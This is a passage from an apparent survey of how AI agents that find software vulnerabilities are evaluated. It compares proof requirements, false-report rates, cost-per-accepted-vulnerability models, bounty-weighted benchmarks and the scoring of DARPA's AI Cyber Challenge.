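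Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026), in *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, had Claude Opus 5.5 do this work for 11 web applications. Other agents judged each finding and wrote a test that had to reproduce the bug in the unmodified application. CrossHair flagged 1,609 functions. The agents judged 226 of these to contain a real bug, and the tests reproduced 221 of those bugs. The agent writing the conditions also noticed 829 other bugs, bringing the total to 1,050.

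The same model then searched the same files directly, and 1,824 of its bugs counted as reproduced, but it missed 73 of CrossHair's 221 bugs, or about a third. CrossHair mostly found crashes on unusual inputs, such as empty text or a missing field, while most of the bugs from the direct search made the program produce a wrong result. The direct search may have missed more than a third, because Granberry and colleagues counted a bug as found by both methods whenever both reported one in the same function.

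Direct search cost about $1,637, including the tests, or $0.90 per bug. The method with CrossHair cost at least $2,821 and found 312 bugs that direct search missed, at about $9 each. That price could be good for a serious vulnerability, but these counts include every kind of bug, and the auditing agents rated about two thirds of the 1,050 as low severity.

A passing test also didn't guarantee a real bug. One of the researchers reviewed 50 bugs from each method without knowing which method had found them, and judged 72% of CrossHair's group and 70% of the others to be real. Most of the rejected ones were intended behavior or couldn't happen in practice. The reviewer accepted 82% of the bugs that a test had triggered through the running application, but just 4 of the 18 that appeared only when a test called the function directly. This supports Antiproof's requirement for a proof on a realistic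 installation.

### What a strict proof leaves out

A proof saves maintainers from working out whether a flaw exists, and it gives them a way to test their fix. But requiring proof also removes correct reports that lack it. In *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 371 known vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Codex Security, OpenAI's commercial scanner, correctly identified 34 of them but provided no working evidence for 17, so requiring proof would have removed half of its correct findings.

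Agents can learn to lose fewer bugs in this way. In the same study, an agent running GLM 5.1 wrote itself instructions based on earlier cases. It then identified 42 of the vulnerabilities instead of 36, and the number without working evidence fell from 18 to 3. Researchers could reproduce all the vulnerabilities in this test on their own machines, so the improvement might be smaller for flaws that depend on outside services or special hardware.

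Logic flaws are harder to confirm because no general signal reveals them. Revelio discards them because a sanitizer can't confirm them. Antiproof can prove some, such as a way around a login, but an expert may need to write a new check for a flaw whose effect fits none of the existing ones. XBOW found a permissions flaw in Redmine, a project management program, only after people had hidden strings by hand in places that an ordinary user shouldn't see. That method works for flaws that expose information, but a flaw that lets a customer use the same discount twice would give the agent no string to return.

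Even retrieving a hidden string doesn't prove that an agent has found a flaw, because the program may be meant to allow that access. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of home storage software that deliberately lets its users read any file on the server.

Developers could estimate how many real bugs a strict rule discards by having experts check a random sample of the rejected candidates. Antiproof, for example, had 16,362 candidates that never led to a triggering PoC. If experts checked 300 of these and found six real vulnerabilities, the estimate for the whole group would be roughly 330, though with a sample of that size it could be off by a factor of two or more. Developers could also keep promising but unproven candidates in a separate list, and measure its precision separately, for maintainers who want to see them, as Mozilla did.

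## Combining tokens, bugs and false reports into one cost

A stricter proof rule uses more tokens and loses some real bugs, but it saves maintainers from reading false reports. To judge whether the trade is worthwhile, an evaluator has to put tokens, bugs and false reports in the same unit, usually dollars per accepted vulnerability.

### The cost of an accepted vulnerability

In May 2026, Pesoli and colleagues published a cost model for what they call bugonomics. It adds up five costs, and dividing their sum by A, the number of accepted vulnerabilities, gives

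cost per accepted vulnerability = (G + V + I + F + M) / A

The table explains each term and works through an example. The counts of 112 reports and 22 accepted vulnerabilities come from the Firefox search in February. The $10,000, the hours and the wage of $150 an hour are invented.

| Term | What it pays for | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, generation | Tokens and tools for the whole search | | $10,000 |
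| V, validation | Reproducing, checking and merging every candidate | 112 × 1 hour | $16,800 |
| I, impact assessment | Working out what an attacker could do with each accepted flaw | 22 × 2 hours | $6,600 |
| F, fix preparation | Writing a patch, tests and an explanation | 22 × 3 hours | $9,900 |
| M, maintainer review | Prioritizing each accepted flaw, reviewing its patch and releasing it | 22 × 4 hours | $13,200 |
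| Total | | | $56,500 |

Each accepted vulnerability costs $2,568, and generation makes up 18% of that. Anthropic hasn't published what the Firefox search cost, so Pesoli and colleagues assumed $5,000 to $20,000 for generation and half an hour to two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour. Generation and checking alone then come to between $482 and $3,455 per accepted vulnerability.

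The formula is easier to interpret in another form. Let v be the cost of checking one candidate, p the share of candidates that become accepted vulnerabilities, and k the cost of the last three terms for one accepted vulnerability. Then

cost per accepted vulnerability = G/A + v/p + k

The first part depends on tokens and yield, and the second on false reports. At $150 per check, Firefox's 20% adds $764 to the cost of each vulnerability, and the 11% from curl's November batch would add $1,350. A has to count distinct vulnerabilities, or a system could lower its apparent cost by reporting the same flaw twice.

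Pesoli and colleagues leave I out of their own formula for an accepted report, which would lower the cost in the example to $2,268. That makes sense when maintainers accept a flaw without evidence of what an attacker could do with it, but producing such evidence can be expensive. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox in a test setup with some of the browser's security features removed, and got two crude exploits.

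M applies only to accepted findings, so V has to include the time maintainers spend rejecting false reports, even though most of V looks like the searcher's own expense. If the searcher in the example sends all 112 reports to the maintainers unchecked and enters zero for V, the cost appears to fall to $1,805 per vulnerability, but the maintainers still have to do the 112 hours of checking.

Ordinary bugs don't fit the model well either. Mozilla fixed most of the other 90 bugs in the Firefox batch. The model includes the cost of checking these bugs, but not the cost of fixing them or the benefit of finding them.

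### When the cheaper search costs more

DeepBinary, the Windows benchmark by Kim and colleagues, has the figures for a simpler version of this calculation. If each report costs c dollars to review, then

cost per unique bug = (token cost + c × reports) / unique bugs

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash spent $208 and submitted 24 reports containing 19 unique bugs. GPT-6 Sol spent $4,318 and submitted 138 reports containing 116.

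| Review cost per report | DeepSeek, cost per unique bug | Sol, cost per unique bug |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $11 | $37 |
| $50 | $74 | $97 |
| $150 | $200 | $216 |
| $357 | $462 | $462 |
| $1,000 | $1,274 | $1,227 |

DeepSeek is cheaper when reviewing a report costs less than about $357, and Sol is cheaper above that. Both models need at least one report for each bug, so their review costs per bug differ only because of reports that add nothing. DeepSeek submitted 5 of these, or 0.26 per unique bug, and Sol submitted 22, or 0.19 per unique bug. At Pesoli and colleagues' wages, $357 pays for 1.4 to 3.6 hours. ImageMagick's maintainers need up to an hour to understand a report, so they would probably find DeepSeek cheaper. curl's team can take days over one report and might find Sol cheaper.

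A difference of one or two reports would change the break-even point a lot. One more wasted report from DeepSeek would lower it to $208, and one fewer would raise it to $1,259. With two fewer, DeepSeek would be cheaper at any review cost. Each model searched each target only once, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The calculation also assumes that every wasted report takes equally long to review. In practice, a replay on a clean machine removes most invalid reports before anyone reads them, so the wasted reports that reach a reviewer are mainly duplicates. The token costs exclude the virtual machines and the judge. The unique bugs are those the benchmark's judge and human reviewers accepted, and Microsoft might not regard them as vulnerabilities.

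Cost per bug also doesn't show how many bugs each search found. At $150 per report, someone who picked the lower average would choose DeepSeek and get 19 bugs instead of 116. The cost of the additional bugs is a more useful measure. Sol's search costs $21,210 more, including review, and finds 97 more bugs, which works out to $219 for each additional bug. Sol is the better choice for anyone who values a bug at more than $219, even though its average cost is higher. Running DeepSeek for longer probably wouldn't close the gap, because it was finding few new bugs by the end.

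### What the OpenBSD search cost

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD shows how easy it is to use the wrong cost when calculating the cost per finding. Pesoli and colleagues recount the figures from Anthropic's launch post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs, which together cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen more findings.

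The $50 covers only the run that found the bug. Nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed, so Anthropic had to pay for all of them, as its post acknowledges. If one run in a thousand finds a particular bug, someone looking for that bug should expect to pay for about a thousand runs.

Some people have made the opposite mistake and called the flaw a "$20,000 bug". That assigns the whole cost of the search to one flaw, though the search also found dozens of others. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, so the average cost per finding is at most $833 for 24 findings or $417 for 48.

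Even that figure is a cost per finding, and Anthropic hasn't published enough to calculate the cost per accepted vulnerability. If OpenBSD's maintainers accepted about a fifth of the findings, as Mozilla did with the Firefox reports, the tokens alone would cost between $2,000 and $4,000 per accepted vulnerability. Checking the findings would add to that cost.

### Weighting bugs by what they are worth

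So far, each bug has counted the same, whether it crashes a machine or gives an attacker control of it. Kim and colleagues instead estimate the value of each bug from Microsoft's maximum bounties. They count a crash as $500, an information leak as $2,000, a flaw that lets an attacker run code through network traffic or a disk image as $5,000, and one that gives an attacker higher privileges as $8,000.

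| Model | Unique bugs | Bugs in the two most serious classes | Estimated bounty | Token cost per $1,000 of bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | 24 | $296,500 | $15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 18 | $160,000 | $61 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | 5 | $57,500 | $72 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 9 | $68,000 | $3 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 2 | $30,000 | $83 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13 | 5 | $38,000 | $132 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 1 | $11,000 | $8 |

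The weighting puts DeepSeek ahead of Grok and GLM ahead of Kimi. DeepSeek's lead is rather fragile. Each time the judge mislabels a privilege-escalation flaw as an information leak, the estimate falls by $6,000. If the judge made this error on two of Grok's 13 information leaks, correcting it would put Grok back ahead.

The total of $661,000 for all seven models is also an overestimate, because it counts a bug once for each model that found it and includes bugs that Microsoft fixed during the following nine months. The 70 distinct defects that still crashed Windows in September would be worth about $131,000 at the same rates.

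*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used the awards that organizations had paid. The benchmark contains 40 known vulnerabilities in 25 systems, with awards from $10 to $30,485. In the detection task, an agent gets the software without a description of any bug and has to write a working attack. The attack succeeds if it stops working once one of the known bugs is fixed, or if it causes certain kinds of damage, such as taking down the server.

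The awards are so uneven that a single lucky find can decide the ranking. Eight agents from early 2025 had up to three attempts at each task. Three of them each detected two of the 40 bugs (5%), with awards totalling $1,025, $1,350 and $2,400. The best agent, Codex with OpenAI's o3, detected five bugs worth $3,720. None of the eight can have found the $30,485 bug, which was worth over three times as much as everything they detected combined.

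BountyBench also lists token costs, which almost certainly cover all 40 tasks, though its description doesn't make clear whether they cover all of them or just one. If they cover all 40, Codex with o3 spent $123 to earn $3,720, about 30 times what it spent. If they cover one task, it spent $4,920 to earn the same amount. Another agent's listed cost was $368, and its limits allowed at most about 2.5 million tokens per task over three attempts. Spending $368 on one task would have meant paying about $150 per million tokens, several times what these models cost.

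Awards also reflect what a particular buyer wants. According to Pesoli and colleagues, one company offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024. That price was for an exclusive, working attack, so it shows little about what an unproven flaw is worth to the people who must fix it.

Counting bugs by severity avoids putting a price on them and lets readers apply their own weights. The counts still depend on who rates the bugs, and Claude rated far more findings high or critical than maintainers did. A bug's age is a poor substitute for its severity. Pesoli and colleagues point out that an old bug may be in code that no attacker can reach, and that someone may already have known about it.

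### How DARPA's contest penalized mistakes

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) had to combine all of this into one score to award prizes. In the 2025 final, seven systems competed for about 143 hours. Under the scoring guide, AIxCC (2025), a system could earn up to 2 points for a working PoC, up to 6 for a patch, and up to 1 for correctly judging another tool's bug report, plus a bonus for matching a PoC with its patch. The points for PoCs, patches and judgments fell by up to half as the deadline approached.

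The organizers then multiplied a system's points on each challenge by an accuracy factor:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the total number of accurate and inaccurate ones. PoCs that failed to reproduce a crash counted as inaccurate, as did patches that fixed nothing or weren't needed. Duplicate PoCs that worked and patches that broke the program's other functions counted as neither.

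Suppose a system immediately submits two working PoCs and two good patches, worth 16 points before any bonus. The table shows how its score falls as it adds faulty PoCs.

| Faulty PoCs | r | Accuracy factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.9375 | 15.0 |
| 6 | 40% | 0.8704 | 13.9 |
| 16 | 20% | 0.5904 | 9.4 |
| 36 | 10% | 0.3439 | 5.5 |

The penalty is very small at first, which encourages guessing. With no mistakes so far, this system would lose less than 0.03 points by submitting a faulty PoC and gain 2 points by submitting a working one, so it should submit any PoC with more than about a 1.3% chance of working. After four mistakes, the threshold rises to about 19%. Maintainers who need an hour or more for each report would want much higher thresholds.

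The organizers wanted to discourage spam while leaving teams room to experiment, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the final. The penalty still decided second place. Without penalties, Theori would have had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits 220.0. Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and Trail of Bits lost 0.6, so Theori came third and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Only 31.7% of Theori's patches were accurate, largely because it submitted many invalid ones on one or two challenges. Shellphish had the smallest penalty, 0.1 points, but finished fifth because it had earned fewer points before penalties.

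The score left out cost, although each team had a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) puts the average cost at about $152 per competition task and compares it with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it doesn't define a task. The winner, Team Atlanta, spent about $103,000, using 87% of its computing budget and 59% of its model budget. A task therefore can't mean one team's work on one of the 53 software challenges, because at $152 each those would add up to only about $56,000 for all seven teams. A task also isn't a bug, so the comparison with bounties doesn't show what a vulnerability cost to find.

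### One score or three numbers

A single score is necessary for a contest and convenient for a buyer, but it can combine unrelated problems. In the DARPA final, the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped working partway through. A third team earned few points for patches because of a bug in the software that submitted them. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that these systems were bad at finding or fixing vulnerabilities.

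A cost per accepted vulnerability has a similar weakness. A search that costs $200 per bug might find 2 bugs or 2,000, and most of the money might go to tokens or to review. Readers can't recover the token cost, the number of accepted vulnerabilities or the number of false reports from the combined cost. It is therefore better to publish all three alongside the combined cost and its assumptions, so that readers can recalculate it with their own wage rates.

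Pesoli and colleagues propose 16 fields that every report on an AI bug search should include. The right-hand column gives examples of studies and programs that supply them, at least in part.

| Field | Examples |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates | Antiproof, Anthropic's dashboard |
| Candidates after merging duplicates | Anthropic's dashboard, though many duplicates remained |
| Reports submitted | DeepBinary, the Firefox search, curl's November batch |
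| Findings accepted | The Firefox search, curl's November batch |
| Precision, or reports reviewed per accepted finding | The Firefox search, curl's November batch; DeepBinary for unique bugs |
| Severity | DeepBinary, the Firefox search |
| Impact or exploitability | DeepBinary, by a model's rating; Antiproof, by proof |
| Evidence for each finding | DeepBinary, Revelio, Antiproof |
| Hours spent on validation | GitHub's pilot, at about two days per project |
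| Hours spent on impact assessment | None |
| Hours of maintainer review | curl's first Mythos scan, as "several hours" |
| Patches and tests | Anthropic's dashboard and GitHub's pilot, for patches |
| Time to the first useful finding | DeepBinary, in output tokens |
| Number of runs and cost of failed ones | DeepBinary, with failed runs included in the total |
| Effort spent building the scaffold | DeepBinary, as 31,200 lines of Python |
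| Cost of computing, models and tools | DeepBinary, Revelio and Antiproof, in part |

Most of the missing data is on the hours people spent, which can affect the total cost far more than the token bill. In the Firefox example, doubling the cost of generation would add $455 to the cost of each accepted vulnerability, while doubling everyone's hours would add $2,114.
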